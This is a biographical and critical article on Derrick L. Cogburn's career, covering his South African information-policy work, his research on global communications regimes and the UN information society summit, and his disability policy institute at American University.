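# Derrick L. Cogburn's career, from information policy in Africa to American University

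## Training at Howard University and information policy in South Africa

Derrick L. Cogburn is a political scientist at American University in Washington, DC, who studies how governments, companies and advocacy groups make rules for the internet and other information technologies. From 1995 to 2000 he worked on information policy in South Africa and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He moved to the University of Michigan in 1999, to Syracuse University in 2004 and to American University in 2009. Cogburn's *Curriculum Vitae* (May 2024) gives these dates. Orbicom's *Cogburn, Derrick L* (2023), a profile on the site of UNESCO's network of communication chairs, gives the same dates for the 1990s, but it carries the page footer of an older CV, so it adds little confirmation.

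Cogburn's first degree, from the University of Oklahoma in 1992, combined African history and political science. He earned his MA (1994) and PhD (1996) in political science at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, with a W.K. Kellogg Foundation fellowship for the doctorate. In 1994 he was a visiting research fellow at the University of the Western Cape and observed South Africa's elections. His dissertation, *Globalization, Information Technology and State Autonomy*, covers the restructuring of South African telecommunications from 1985 to 1995, from apartheid into the first year of democratic government. The phrase "state autonomy" recurs in his work of this period, and Cogburn (2002) defines it in *Emergent Global Information Infrastructure/Global Information Society* as a state's ability to exercise sovereignty in practice.

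### From Buenos Aires to Midrand

While Cogburn was finishing his doctorate, governments were arguing over who would write the rules for the "information society", the 1990s policy term for an economy and public life organised around digital networks and information. US Vice President Al Gore had set out an American plan in March 1994, in a speech to the first World Telecommunication Development Conference in Buenos Aires. In *The Global Information Infrastructure*, the US government's Information Infrastructure Task Force turned the speech into a programme with five principles: private investment, competition, open access to networks, flexible regulation and universal service. Ministers of the Group of Seven industrial countries (G7) then met in Brussels on 25–26 February 1995 (G7 Research Group, *Global Information Society*) and adopted eight principles. *Globalization and Governance in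 Cyberspace* (Cogburn 2000) reproduces the list, and all five of Gore's principles are recognisable in it.

Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's deputy president, was the only prominent speaker from the developing world in Brussels. He told the ministers that the eight participating countries, including Russia, could not build a global information society by themselves, and he offered to host a wider meeting in South Africa. The Information Society and Development conference took place from 13 to 15 May 1996 at Midrand, near Johannesburg. Cogburn's 2002 paper incorrectly dates it to June, but an earlier version of the paper and the SA Communication Service's *Launch of the ISAD Conference* (1996) both give the May dates. In *Opening Address by Executive Deputy President Thabo Mbeki* (1996), Mbeki named infrastructure, content and finance as the conference's three pillars. He warned that the technology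 "could serve to entrench and widen this gap" between rich and poor countries.

The conference opened with a business round table. CORDIS's *ISAD Round Table calls for active participation of business community* reported for the European Commission that its members agreed the information society would not go ahead without the full participation of commerce. By Cogburn's account, the industrial countries hoped that the developing countries would simply endorse the Brussels principles, but the developing countries, led by South Africa, refused. After some near crises behind the scenes, the delegates accepted a longer list that added creating jobs, language diversity and narrowing the infrastructure gap. CORDIS's *Conclusions of Information Society and Development Conference* records the outcome as the chair's conclusions, which do not bind governments.

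Egypt offered to host a second conference the following year, but it never took place. The World Bank and Canada held a different one in Toronto in June 1997, where Jay Naidoo, South Africa's communications minister, insisted that it was not the promised sequel. Six months after the Midrand conference, Edwin Blake (1996), a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, wrote that the developing world was interested in development and the developed world in marketing. He also found South Africa's follow-up much less impressive than its preparations. Blake's paper is, as he says, irreverent and personal, but Cogburn came to much the same view four years later.

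### The Commission and the Centre

Cogburn had several roles in these events at once. His longest-lasting role was with the Global Information Infrastructure Commission (GIIC), a group of company heads who wanted private business to lead the building of the new networks. They launched it in Brussels in February 1995, alongside the ministers' meeting, and its fifty members pledged three years of work. UIA's entry in a yearbook of international organisations, *Global Information Infrastructure Commission (GIIC)*, instead dates the founding to a meeting that the World Bank hosted in July 1995. Cogburn and Charles (2000), who wrote *New Global Rules for E-Commerce* as the Commission's deputy director, both place the launch in Brussels.

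The Commission was a project at CSIS. Executives of Global TeleSystems, Siemens and Fujitsu co-chaired it, and W. Bowman Cutter of the investment firm Warburg Pincus was its managing director. Neither Charles nor Cogburn's CV names a funder, so it is unclear how much of the money came from the members' companies.

In 1995 Cogburn joined CSIS as a telecommunications research fellow and became the Commission's Africa regional director. From 1998 to 2000 he was executive director of its first regional branch, GIIC Africa. The branch opened in May 1998 at Africa Telecom, a conference in South Africa whose programme committee included Cogburn, and aimed to bring together fifty African business leaders. In *Escaping the information dirt track*, reported from a Commission conference in Nigeria, Beresford (2000) described the conditions they faced. She cited African Telecommunications Union figures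 showing that the continent had 12% of the world's population, 2% of its telephone lines and less than 1% of its internet connections. A call between two neighbouring African states would probably travel through a European city such as London.

The Commission's work overlapped with that of the United Nations. In 1995–96 Cogburn sat on the working group that drafted the African Information Society Initiative, a plan for every African country to prepare its own strategy for information infrastructure. The group worked mostly online and met in person only twice, in Cairo and Addis Ababa. The Commission hosted the lunch at Midrand where the plan was publicly launched, and the UN Economic Commission for Africa counted its executive secretary's speech on the plan among the highlights of the conference. The following year Cogburn and N.J. Hafkin edited a book on national infrastructure in Africa,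 which CSIS and the UN commission published together.

Cogburn also worked at the Centre for Information Society Development in Africa, part of South Africa's national research organisation, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR). He had joined the CSIR as a research fellow and consultant in 1995, and was the Centre's deputy director in 1996–97 and its director from 1997 to 1999. His CV does not list the Centre's budget or funder. His publications from those years suggest the kind of work he did there. They include a survey of the information technology sector for a South African government department and a World Bank report on community information centres, which were shared local sites offering communication services to people who had none at home.

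He also advised South Africa's Department of Foreign Affairs and its Department of Arts, Culture, Science and Technology on information technology in 1995–96, and was a World Bank consultant for the Midrand conference. Foreign Affairs began planning the conference, Arts and Culture took over, and the Department of Communications seized control as the opening approached. Cogburn cites this struggle as evidence that more and more ministries wanted a say in communications policy. He does not mention there that he had advised the first two departments.

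From 1995 to 1999 he also advised the National Information Technology Forum, an umbrella body for South African organisations in the field. In its position paper for Midrand, the South African government (1996) thanked the Forum for much of the hard work and thinking behind the text. It is unknown how much of that Cogburn contributed.

### The 2002 paper

From his work in these years, Cogburn developed a theory of how the world's communications rules were changing. He presented an early version to the Telecommunications Policy Research Conference in 2001 and published the fullest version in December 2002 through UNU-WIDER, the UN University's development economics institute in Helsinki. A journal version, *Governing global information and communications policy*, appeared in *Telecommunications Policy* in 2003, and a book chapter with a nearly identical abstract, *Emergent Regime Formation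 for the Information Society and the Impact on Africa*, followed in 2006.

The paper starts from an old puzzle in international relations, which is how sovereign states cooperate without a world government to make and enforce rules. In 1983 the political scientist Stephen Krasner offered an answer by defining an international regime as the "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of world affairs. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right, such as the belief that a national telephone network is a natural monopoly. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific acts, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices.

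Cogburn adopts this scheme but replaces Krasner's decision-making procedures with enforcement mechanisms, which steers the analysis towards bodies able to penalise a government. He argues that too many scholars using regime theory treated the state as a single actor and ignored its internal disputes, and that most paid too little attention to companies and other non-state groups. To correct for this, he borrows the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts whose shared beliefs shape how governments define a policy problem and what they accept as a solution.

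The old telephone regime had a small and comfortable community of this kind. It centred on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for the field, and took in the ministries, the state monopolies for post and telephones, and a handful of equipment suppliers in each capital. Many ITU officials had come from the monopolies. Cogburn contrasts this arrangement with the one he saw emerging:

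| | Telephone regime | Emerging information regime |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Natural monopoly, little competition | Privatised and competitive |
| Subject | Telecommunications | Also broadcasting, health, education, small business and debt management |
| Government | One ministry | Many, including education, health, trade and finance |
| Industry | Telephone companies and their suppliers | Also content, internet and e-commerce firms |
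| People with a stake | Telecommunications staff and experts | Also nurses, teachers and small-business owners |
| Epistemic community | Narrow | Wide |

Much of the right-hand column resembles what specialists now call multistakeholder governance, where companies, civil society and technical experts take part in rule-making alongside governments. The column describes what the new regime could become. Cogburn's findings about what was happening are gloomier than the table alone suggests.

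Cogburn lists his methods as participant observation, outside observation, in-depth interviews and document analysis, all applied to a single case. He chose South Africa for several reasons, including its 1996 telecommunications reform, its founding membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its political weight in Africa. But the pages on South Africa rely mostly on one document, the government's 2000 Green Paper on Electronic Commerce. Cogburn quotes no interviewee and does not say how many people he interviewed. In the earlier version, he wrote that he had lacked the time to analyse his data thoroughly, asked readers to treat all the findings with caution, and doubted that one country could support broad conclusions. The 2002 paper has no section on the study's limits, though its findings are largely the same.

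The case continues the subject of Cogburn's dissertation. He had returned to it in "Globalization and State Autonomy in the Information Age" (*Journal of International Affairs*, spring 1998), which he cites in 2002 on the 1996 reforms. After those reforms, the national operator, Telkom, had two foreign partners, SBC of the United States and Telekom Malaysia, and kept its monopoly on basic fixed-line service. But South Africa's offer under the WTO's 1997 agreement on basic telecommunications obliged it to open the market by 2002. Only five African countries made offers that the WTO accepted. In electronic commerce, the Green Paper required any South African rules to be compatible with international frameworks, and the revenue service was willing to follow tax principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial countries.

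South Africa resisted more than this suggests. It stayed out of the WTO's Information Technology Agreement, which would have cut tariffs on most information technology products to almost nothing. Its officials questioned the legitimacy of ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet domain names, and wanted national governments to manage country domains as a national asset. The Reserve Bank wanted to let only banks issue electronic money. This evidence suggests that the state had given up a good deal of its freedom over telephones but much less over domain names or payments. Cogburn reports this difference but does not explore it.

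Cogburn's main claim is that two camps disagreed about the purpose of the new regime, and he judged that the camp seeking a predictable legal setting for global electronic commerce was winning over the one that wanted a broad information society with better schools, clinics and public access. He based this partly on the sequence of meetings, which the earlier version describes most fully. The sequel to the Midrand meeting never happened, while in 1998 the OECD held a ministerial conference on electronic commerce and invited a few developing countries, many of which complained that their interests did not count.

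The rest of his case is a list of fifteen emerging norms. Several are commercial, such as tax-free internet trade and a common global commercial code. The list also includes universal access, local content, labour and training, but the wording often ties these social aims to trade. He treats poor access as a problem because it limits global e-commerce, and local content as important because e-commerce needs it to reach its full potential. This supports his argument, but the wording is his own. He traces none of the fifteen norms to a treaty or a negotiating text, so the list amounts to the judgement of a well-placed observer. He recommends that developing countries pursue "effective access", by which he means making the most of a seat in the organisations that take the decisions.

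### The Commission's role and the WTO's

Besides the WTO, Cogburn names ten bodies, or pairs of bodies, as the most important in governing the new regime. One of the pairs is the GIIC and another business group, the Global Business Dialogue. He credits the two with shaping principles, values and norms, but not with making or enforcing rules. He had directed the GIIC's Africa work for about five years but does not mention this in the paper. The first page gives his post at Michigan, and the acknowledgements list grants from the university, the Kellogg Foundation and the Alliance for Community Technology.

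That omission is a good reason to doubt the Commission's place on the list, because Cogburn cites no decision that it changed, and people tend to overrate organisations they have helped to run. The omission is a weaker reason to doubt the main finding, which goes against the Commission's programme. Charles wanted governments to rely on business self-regulation in electronic commerce, although she also said that keeping developing countries in the discussion was one of the Commission's key functions. The Global Information Infrastructure Commission's *Declaration Regarding the First Phase of the United Nations World Summit* (2003) asked governments for competition, private investment, lighter regulation and freer trade. These requests are close to the commercial agenda that Cogburn thought was crowding out the social one. His posts also gave him the access that participant observation needs,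 and a sentence saying so would have let readers judge both the access and the risk of bias.

Cogburn saw "little doubt" that the WTO would be the centrepiece of the new regime. He was largely right about telecommunications and intellectual property. The 1997 agreement committed South Africa to opening its telecommunications market, and the government amended its intellectual property law to comply with WTO rules. The effect of such commitments inside the country is a separate question. Gillwald's *Wire Less*, a thesis on a decade of South African telecommunications reform, starts from the failure to deliver affordable access and looks for the causes in the dealings between a changing state and the industry.

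The prediction did much worse in electronic commerce. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and kept renewing that temporary promise, but they could not agree on wider rules. A group of members finally settled the text of an e-commerce agreement in July 2024, without the United States. The WTO had looked central because of its enforcement, which weakened in December 2019 when American vetoes on new judges left its appeals body unable to hear cases. Domain names stayed with ICANN, and the European Union's privacy law became the model for many other countries. Cogburn had expected a spread of organisations around the WTO, and that part of his forecast has held up better than the central role he gave the WTO itself. He also underrated the World Summit on the Information Society, which he described in 2002 as a "somewhat hopeful attempt" by the ITU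 to recover its old role. UN members renewed the summit's process in 2025, and by then Cogburn had spent years studying whose views were heard in it.

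## Michigan and Syracuse: online collaboration and the UN summit on the information society

Cogburn joined the University of Michigan's School of Information in 1999 as a visiting assistant professor. From 2000 to 2004 he was an assistant professor there and in the university's Center for Afroamerican and African Studies. He then moved to the School of Information Studies at Syracuse University, where he became an associate professor with tenure in 2008. Until 2009 he also held a research post at the Moynihan Institute of Global Affairs, in Syracuse's Maxwell School.

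Cogburn's CV lists two other posts that overlapped with these, as an adjunct professor at American University from 1999 to 2005 and as a visiting professor at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg from 1998 to 2008. Appointments in both countries let him teach one course to American and South African students at the same time, and his research on online collaboration began with that course.

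### COTELCO and the Global Graduate Seminar

The model for the course came from the natural sciences. In 1989 the computer scientist William Wulf described a "collaboratory", a laboratory without walls where researchers could talk to colleagues, use instruments and share data wherever they were. The US National Research Council promoted the idea in a 1993 report, with oceanography, space physics and molecular biology as its examples. In *Globally-Distributed Collaborative Learning and Human Capacity Development in the Knowledge Economy*, a chapter from his Michigan years, Cogburn argued that members of a collaboratory need habits of communication and agreed principles, norms and rules as well as software. He used much the same vocabulary for international regimes in his 2002 paper.

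In 1999 Cogburn founded the Collaboratory on Technology-Enhanced Learning Communities (COTELCO) at Michigan to study what helps people in developed and developing countries work together at a distance. He has directed it at Michigan, then Syracuse, and now American University. It started with small grants. The Kellogg Foundation gave him $75,000 for 1998–99, another $60,000 came through a Kellogg-backed alliance at Michigan by 2001, and UNESCO added $5,000. He was also one of nine investigators on a project on collaboration in science, to which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $2.4 million over five years.

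COTELCO's main activity was an annual graduate seminar on globalisation and the information society, held from January to April. It linked Michigan, American University, the University of the Witwatersrand and the University of Fort Hare, a historically black university in South Africa's Eastern Cape. Cogburn lectured over the internet from whichever campus he was on, and each university had a computer lab and a site coordinator. During the lecture, students could hear him, see slides, ask questions and chat with teammates. They needed only a recent web browser and a dial-up connection, because Cogburn and his colleagues had chosen commercial tools that would work on South African networks. Nanette Levinson, who directed American University's international communication programme, became his main partner in research on the seminar.

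Cogburn divided each class into five teams, each with no more than two students from any one university. Each team played one kind of participant in world politics: multinational companies, rich-country governments, developing-country governments, intergovernmental organisations or non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Over thirteen weeks the members agreed on working rules, did a small pilot project, and ended with a joint paper, a presentation and a debate. Cogburn describes the assignment as random, but also says he took names from each university's class list in alphabetical order.

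The chapter covers the pilot years, 1999 to 2001. The sample had 55 students (23, 16 and 16), and judging by the percentages, about 45 answered the main questions.

| Survey answer, 1999–2001 | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed most or all of the lectures | 33 | 73% |
| Would take a similar seminar again | 32 | 71% |
| Would recommend the course "as is" to a friend | 25 | 56% |
| Saw their team as a learning community | 34 | 76% |
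| Found the team approach valuable | 41 | 91% |
| Preferred lectures with the professor in the room | 27 | 61% |
| Preferred lectures with the professor elsewhere | 11 | 25% |

These are good ratings for a course that depended on dial-up connections across seven time zones. But they measure satisfaction, and the students were answering a compulsory survey for the professor who graded them. Cogburn also reports that 79% of those who finished earned at least a B-minus, but warns that this figure is misleading because it excludes everyone who dropped the course. He had no comparison class, so the results do not show whether students learned more or less than they would have in an ordinary seminar.

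His figures give little support to his expectation that teams which grew into learning communities would do better work. The team with the strongest sense of community had the second-lowest average score, 84 out of 100. The team playing rich-country governments had the highest, 93, and the NGO team had the lowest, 82, although students liked the NGO role most. With three to five members per team each year, a couple of able or absent students could account for any of these gaps.

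The written comments are more informative than the scores. Students complained of uneven workloads, occasional low participation by South African teammates, technical failures, the time difference, and clashing ideas about academic standards. Firewalls blocked several of the NGO team's early online meetings, and the frustration set back its collaboration. Teams did better when a member knew how to run a group and when at least one South African member stayed active despite serious technical problems.

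Cogburn and Levinson wrote about the seminar together several times. In a 2003 article in *International Studies Perspectives*, they looked for the factors that help cross-national teams succeed. Cogburn and Levinson (2008), in *Teaching Globalization, Globally*, extended the study to 1999–2006. They asked whether universities in rich and poor countries could use off-the-shelf web tools to deliver an advanced seminar, drawing on students' written evaluations and post-course surveys. These sources, along with seven years of running the seminar, are fair evidence that it was workable, but much weaker evidence of what the students learned.

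### The "partners or pawns" argument

The seminar also brought Cogburn's students into a real negotiation, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Cogburn (2005), in *Teaching Global Governance in International Communication*, describes South African and American students working on the summit in virtual teams with civil society groups. Delegates to a 1998 ITU conference had called for the summit without any debate, according to the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society organisations (APC (2006)). The UN General Assembly then invited civil society and business to take part alongside governments, which made WSIS an early test of multistakeholder governance.

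Cogburn asked whether the newcomers would be partners in this process or only pawns whose presence let governments call the summit inclusive. He answered step by step in *Global Internet Governance*, his slides for a February 2004 ITU meeting on internet governance.

Cogburn began by arguing that small networks of experts make policy, more than the institutions that employ them. Their influence comes from knowledge, since governments facing a complex subject find it easier to agree on rules once the experts agree on the facts. The experts meet at international conferences, but a conference is only one stage of the bargaining. Delegates who want influence must also take part in the preparatory meetings, the drafting of the declaration and the follow-up, and they need people in the cities where policy is made year-round.

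Cogburn listed ten series of conferences that mattered for information policy, and marked five as invitation-only and the WTO's as open only to members. One of the five was the annual meeting of the Global Information Infrastructure Commission, his former employer. Developing countries and civil society groups attended some of the ten but had little effect, and Cogburn attributed the walkout at the WTO's 2003 meeting in Cancún to frustration over this. He listed several causes for their lack of influence, including difficulty getting timely information, poor use of the money available for participation, and a shortage of technical and policy expertise at home.

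His remedy was a policy collaboratory for WSIS that would offer web conferences, breakout rooms for strategy sessions, training and a shared document library, so that people who could not fly to Geneva could help prepare positions and get to know the experts. The seminar's students would contribute research as a "novice" epistemic community.

Cogburn's account of the problem is more convincing than his remedy. Online tools can help a delegate who lacks documents or advice, but they don't get anyone into the invitation-only meetings where his own list suggests much of the influence lies. WSIS was the most favourable case he could have picked, because its meetings were already partly open.

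He planned to test the idea by surveying, interviewing and observing people from government, business and civil society before and after he introduced the tools, between the Geneva and Tunis meetings. The plan had no comparison group. The summit's second phase also had a different agenda, focused on internet governance and finance, so a change in influence between the two meetings could have had several causes. The project was also short of money. The NSF rejected a five-year proposal for $490,482 in 2003 and a three-year one for $188,040 in 2004. Cogburn did win grants under the project's title, "From Pawns to Partners", including $10,000 from Michigan's International Institute and about $5,500 in equipment from Hewlett-Packard.

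### What the summit studies found

For *Diversity Matters, Even at a Distance* (2004), Cogburn used an international survey and archival records to study how civil society groups used online communication in the summit's first phase. Most relied on e-mail lists, although some people had tried to introduce more advanced tools. The groups were ready to work together and trusted one another, judging each other competent and feeling some personal bond. Many belonged to global policy networks with links to recognised experts. They took part in nearly all of the summit's policy processes and produced a coherent programme with a social emphasis, but had "limited overall influence" on the final outcome.

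That last finding casts doubt on the remedy, because civil society already had the trust, expert contacts and common position that the collaboratory was meant to build, yet it changed little in the official texts. Cogburn's recommendations, which The Communication Initiative, a development website, summarises, roughly reflect the view that e-mail lists are poor tools and that better ones would have done more. He wanted organisers to offer voice, video and shared documents for every part of the second phase, along with live remote access to the meeting rooms. He also addressed problems that software would not have solved, calling for training in diplomacy and urging civil society to settle who represented whom, make its decisions openly and deal with complaints of cliquishness.

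In *Partners or pawns?* (2005), Cogburn widened the comparison to other participants in the summit. He combined quantitative and qualitative evidence and found that people from developing countries and civil society had influenced the process less effectively than other participants. Two related conference papers, from 2005 and 2008, have "perceived policy power" in their titles. Perceived power is worth studying, but it can differ from people's actual influence on a declaration.

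Other researchers found similarly divided views. *Through the looking glass* (Cammaerts, 2005) drew on a separate worldwide survey of civil society participation in WSIS, in which some people saw the glass as half full, others as half empty and a few as completely empty. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) interviewed forty key participants and commissioned case studies in Bangladesh, Ecuador, Ethiopia, India and Kenya. APC credited the summit with creating a framework for debating internet governance and the financing of infrastructure, but judged that it had failed to bring the fields of information technology and international development together.

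Cogburn returned to the question twelve years later in *Transnational Advocacy Networks in the Information Society* (2017), which follows civil society from WSIS into the two bodies that came out of it, the Global Alliance for ICT and Development and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). He attributes civil society's weakness at the summit to its numbers, disagreements and lack of money. Governments, by contrast, had diplomatic services, and companies could use the International Chamber of Commerce as a secretariat.

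He reports "mixed results". In some of the UN processes, civil society participants were little more than pawns, but a few advocacy networks became very effective. His main example is the Internet Governance Caucus, a civil society network that formed around WSIS and continued after it ended. By his account, the successful networks built close ties with experts, overcame their reluctance to work with governments and companies, used technology well, and developed solid structures of their own.

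This list is plausible, and online tools have a smaller part in it than in the 2004 slides. It is harder to say which of the traits caused the success. Some may be results of survival, since a network that lasts has more time to build structures and make friends in government. A network can also last without having influence. The book's chapter on the summit includes three regression analyses, but a regression on data like these can only find associations, not separate the effect of online tools from the other advantages of well-connected groups. The studies from 2004 to 2017 are therefore good evidence that civil society gained a place in the process, but much weaker evidence that online collaboration gave it more influence over the results.

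Cogburn also took part in much of what he describes. He sat on the Global Alliance's high-level advisory panel from 2006, and the book has a chapter on what went right and wrong in the Alliance, which closed in 2010. He is open about his involvement in the book, unlike in the 2002 paper. He mentions decades of participant observation in the preface, and covers his years with the Global Information Infrastructure Commission in the acknowledgements and author's note. He also edits the Palgrave series that published the book, so the series editor could not review the manuscript independently.

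### Two research groups at Syracuse

At Syracuse Cogburn joined the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who studied and commented on internet policy with support from the Ford Foundation. His colleagues in the project included Milton Mueller, Lee McKnight and John Mathiason of Syracuse and Hans Klein of the Georgia Institute of Technology. The five published "The US Role in Global Internet Governance" in *IEEE Communications Magazine* in December 2005, a month after the Tunis meeting. It addressed the summit's most bitter dispute. The US government had the final say over changes to the root zone, the master list at the top of the internet's domain name system, and many other governments objected to one country holding that power. The three-page article is more a contribution to that debate than a piece of research.

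He remained affiliated with Syracuse after moving to American University. An undated profile on the Internet Governance Project's site lists him as a visiting associate professor at Syracuse as well, and his CV gives his position there from 2009 to 2012 as chief research scientist.

His other large project at Syracuse dealt with NGOs in general. With Margaret Hermann and Hans Peter Schmitz, he won $499,999 from the NSF for 2005–07 to study how transnational NGOs govern themselves, who leads them and what makes them effective. The NSF had turned down both of his proposals on policy collaboratories, so this was his first big NSF grant for work on civil society. The project also addressed questions he had raised at the end of the 2004 paper about how civil society organisations should run themselves and whom they speak for.

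### The Internet Governance Forum and the 2025 review

The governments in Tunis could not settle the dispute over the root zone. They asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum where everyone with a stake in the internet could discuss policy, and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has met every year since 2006. It makes no binding decisions. It also had no guarantee of survival for its first twenty years, because the General Assembly renewed it only for fixed terms, five years in 2010 and ten in 2015.

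The Assembly changed this on 17 December 2025, at the end of its twenty-year review of WSIS. The *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted without a vote according to UN General Assembly records, made the IGF a permanent UN forum and kept its secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Member states invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the forum within the Assembly's 2025–26 session. They also asked the forum to report its results to other UN bodies and told it to set up a dialogue among governments, with other groups taking part. The next full review is due in 2035.

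In April 2026 the UN held an expert meeting in New York on how to carry out the new mandate (Internet Governance Forum, 2026). The first annual meeting since the decision will take place in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026 (APC, 2026).

Making the forum permanent secures the place civil society won at WSIS but gives the forum no power to make rules. In the resolution, member states also acknowledged a problem Cogburn had complained of in 2004: many developing countries still face financial, technical and institutional barriers to taking part in digital policy-making. Over the same twenty years, the share of people using the internet rose from just over 15% to 74%, although it is still only 23% in low-income countries. Far more people can now join a meeting online than when Cogburn proposed his collaboratory, but the gap in participation it was supposed to close remains.

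## American University and the Institute on Disability and Public Policy

Cogburn, a former adjunct at American University, returned in 2009 as a tenured associate professor in its School of International Service. He received a second tenured post in the university's Kogod School of Business in 2017 and became a full professor in both schools in 2018. These dates come from his CV. His American University staff profile, *Derrick Cogburn*, lists him in the Department of Environment, Development and Health at the School of International Service and in Information Technology and Analytics at Kogod.

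In 2024–25 he taught mostly at Kogod. His courses there covered information technology in both semesters, big data and text mining in the autumn, and advanced text analytics and machine learning in the spring. He also taught a final-year seminar on inclusive sustainable development for the School of International Service. In mid-2026 the American University news story *How Research Took SIS Grad Students to the United Nations* still described him as a professor in both schools and as executive director of the Institute on Disability and Public Policy (IDPP), which he has led since 2011.

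### A master's degree for disability advocates

Cogburn had begun working on disability at Syracuse. In 2005 he and Peter Blanck, a disability law scholar there, won $2.5 million from a federal research institute for a five-year project on job placement. The NSF gave Cogburn about $298,000 in 2008 and 2009 to study how to make online organisations accessible.

The IDPP grew out of this work and COTELCO, his research centre on online collaboration. D'Amour (2011) reported in *Opening Virtual Doors for People with Disabilities* that the institute's founders were responding to the shortage of disabled policymakers. Cogburn told her that he wanted to develop "a cadre of leaders who can address public policy". The institute started with the region covered by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). IFES, an organisation that supports elections, estimated in *Advancing Disability Rights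 in Southeast Asia through Regional Network of Advocates* that the region had almost 90 million disabled people.

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese grant-making body, funded the Institute on Disability and Public Policy. Cogburn received the foundation's first two awards as subcontracts, one from the National Technical Institute for the Deaf in Rochester, New York, and one from the Asia-Pacific Development Center on Disability in Bangkok. By October 2011 the network had nine academic institutions and two outreach partners, according to the institute's press release *Application Opens for World's First Virtual Master's in Disability Policy* (2011).

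The main programme was a one-year online master's degree in comparative and international disability policy, awarded by the School of International Service. The first ten students, from across Southeast Asia, spent two weeks together in July 2011 and began their courses in September. Four were blind, three were deaf and three had impaired mobility. Nippon fellowships covered all their costs. Luis Gallegos, a former Ecuadorian ambassador to the United States, joined as an adjunct to teach a course on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD).

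Cogburn's team designed the classes for the slowest internet connections, as he had for the seminar with South Africa. Students had live captions and sign language interpretation, and the readings and lectures were on a single website. The team also set out to develop a better screen reader, software that reads text aloud for blind users. Cogburn and his colleagues later wrote conference papers on the face-to-face residencies (2014) and on training lecturers to teach accessible online classes (2015).

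He hoped to reach 25 students a year and to extend the programme to Latin America and Africa. It is unclear how many students it trained in all or when the last class graduated, so the value of the investment is hard to judge. The April 2011 award alone comes to about $200,000 for each student in the first class, although the foundation was also funding the partner network.

| Award from the Nippon Foundation | Date | Amount |
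|---|---|---|
| Phase I, through the Rochester institute | April 2010 | $99,867 |
| Phase II, through the Bangkok centre | August 2010 | $182,918 |
| Year I | April 2011 | $1,999,893 |
| Year II | August 2012 | $1,680,400 |
| Year III | June 2014 | $1,004,705 |
| Year IV | June 2015 | $998,800 |
| Year V, "Regional Transition" | June 2016 | $445,909 |

The seven awards total $6.4 million. The first six make up about four-fifths of all the research money Cogburn lists as principal investigator, so the institute depended heavily on one funder. He shared the seventh with Louis Goodman, a former dean of the School of International Service. Its full title ends in "Research and Advising", which suggests the foundation was winding down its support for the degree.

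In January 2017 Cogburn asked the foundation for another $481,183 to work on accessible global governance, and in July he and Goodman asked the government of Gabon for $401,497 to help it write a national disability strategy. Both bids failed, as did a $5 million proposal to the NSF for apps to make neighbourhoods more accessible. The IDPP continued as a research group. At the UN in June 2026, Cogburn and his student researchers launched an online dashboard that tracks how 170 countries are carrying out the CRPD.

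### What the CRPD requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the CRPD in December 2006. Its fifty articles cover subjects from education to sport and treat access to them as a right of disabled people, whereas older policies had often treated it as charity. By Cogburn's count, 186 countries had ratified it by July 2023, including all ten states then in ASEAN. Bangkok Post's *A new era begins for the disabled in Asean* noted that the whole bloc had previously joined only the treaties on women's and children's rights.

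Article 29, on political and public life, requires governments to make voting procedures, buildings and materials accessible, protect the secret ballot, and let disabled voters choose someone to help them if they need it. Governments must also protect disabled people's right to stand for election and hold office, and encourage them to join parties and form organisations that represent them at every level, including internationally. Article 4 adds a duty to consult those organisations when making laws and policies that affect disabled people. Practice in Southeast Asia falls well short, and IFES found that most polling stations there lacked aids such as ramps and braille ballot guides.

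The treaty is vaguer about the UN's own meetings. In their 2019 conference paper *Technology and Grassroots Inclusion in Global Governance*, Trevisan and Cogburn point out that the treaty protects the right to organise internationally but does not mention the obstacles disabled people face in global governance. Article 32 comes closest by requiring international cooperation to be accessible, and its main example is development programmes.

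The United States signed the CRPD in 2009 but has never ratified it. Cogburn was in the chamber when the Senate voted it down in 2012. In American University's 2023 podcast *Disability Rights are Human Rights*, he regretted that disability policy was no longer bipartisan and argued that the Senate could have addressed concerns about national sovereignty by attaching reservations to the treaty.

### Disabled people at UN meetings

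In 1992 the UN recognised nine "Major Groups", including women, farmers and trade unions, and gave them a formal way to take part in its work on sustainable development. Disabled people were not one of the nine. A 2012 General Assembly resolution named them only as one of several "other stakeholders".

Cogburn studied the effects of this in 2015–16. His report, *Accessibility in Global Governance: The (In)visibility of Persons with Disabilities*, came from a project that interviewed experts in UN agencies, disability organisations and universities. The interviews suggested that education in fields such as law and public policy helps advocates. Cost was a major obstacle, since attending a UN conference can cost more than $5,000, and many disabled delegates must also bring an assistant or interpreter. Cogburn presented the report in June 2016 at UN headquarters, during the annual conference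 of countries that have joined the CRPD. DINF's *Challenges and Opportunities*, the programme for a session that month, lists Filippo Trevisan, a communication scholar at American University, as the IDPP's deputy director.

That year Cogburn also built a policy collaboratory for disability advocates, like the one he had once proposed for WSIS. The advocates wanted to influence Habitat III, a UN conference on cities held in Quito in October 2016, because early drafts of its agreement did not mention disabled people. UN officials appointed 55 people to an advocacy network. Victor Pineda, an expert on inclusive cities at the University of California, Berkeley, coordinated the network, and Cogburn ran the online platform, which offered a member directory, a document library and web conferences.

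By the end of negotiations in September, the agreement had fifteen references to disabled people, including a separate paragraph. In *Building Accessible Cyberinfrastructure in the Global Disability Community*, a paper for the 2017 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, Cogburn, Trevisan and colleagues call the network "surprisingly robust and effective". The references are a concrete gain, but it is hard to say who won them. The UN officials who set up the network also wanted disability in the text, and the paper does not compare the network's results with those of advocates who worked without the platform.

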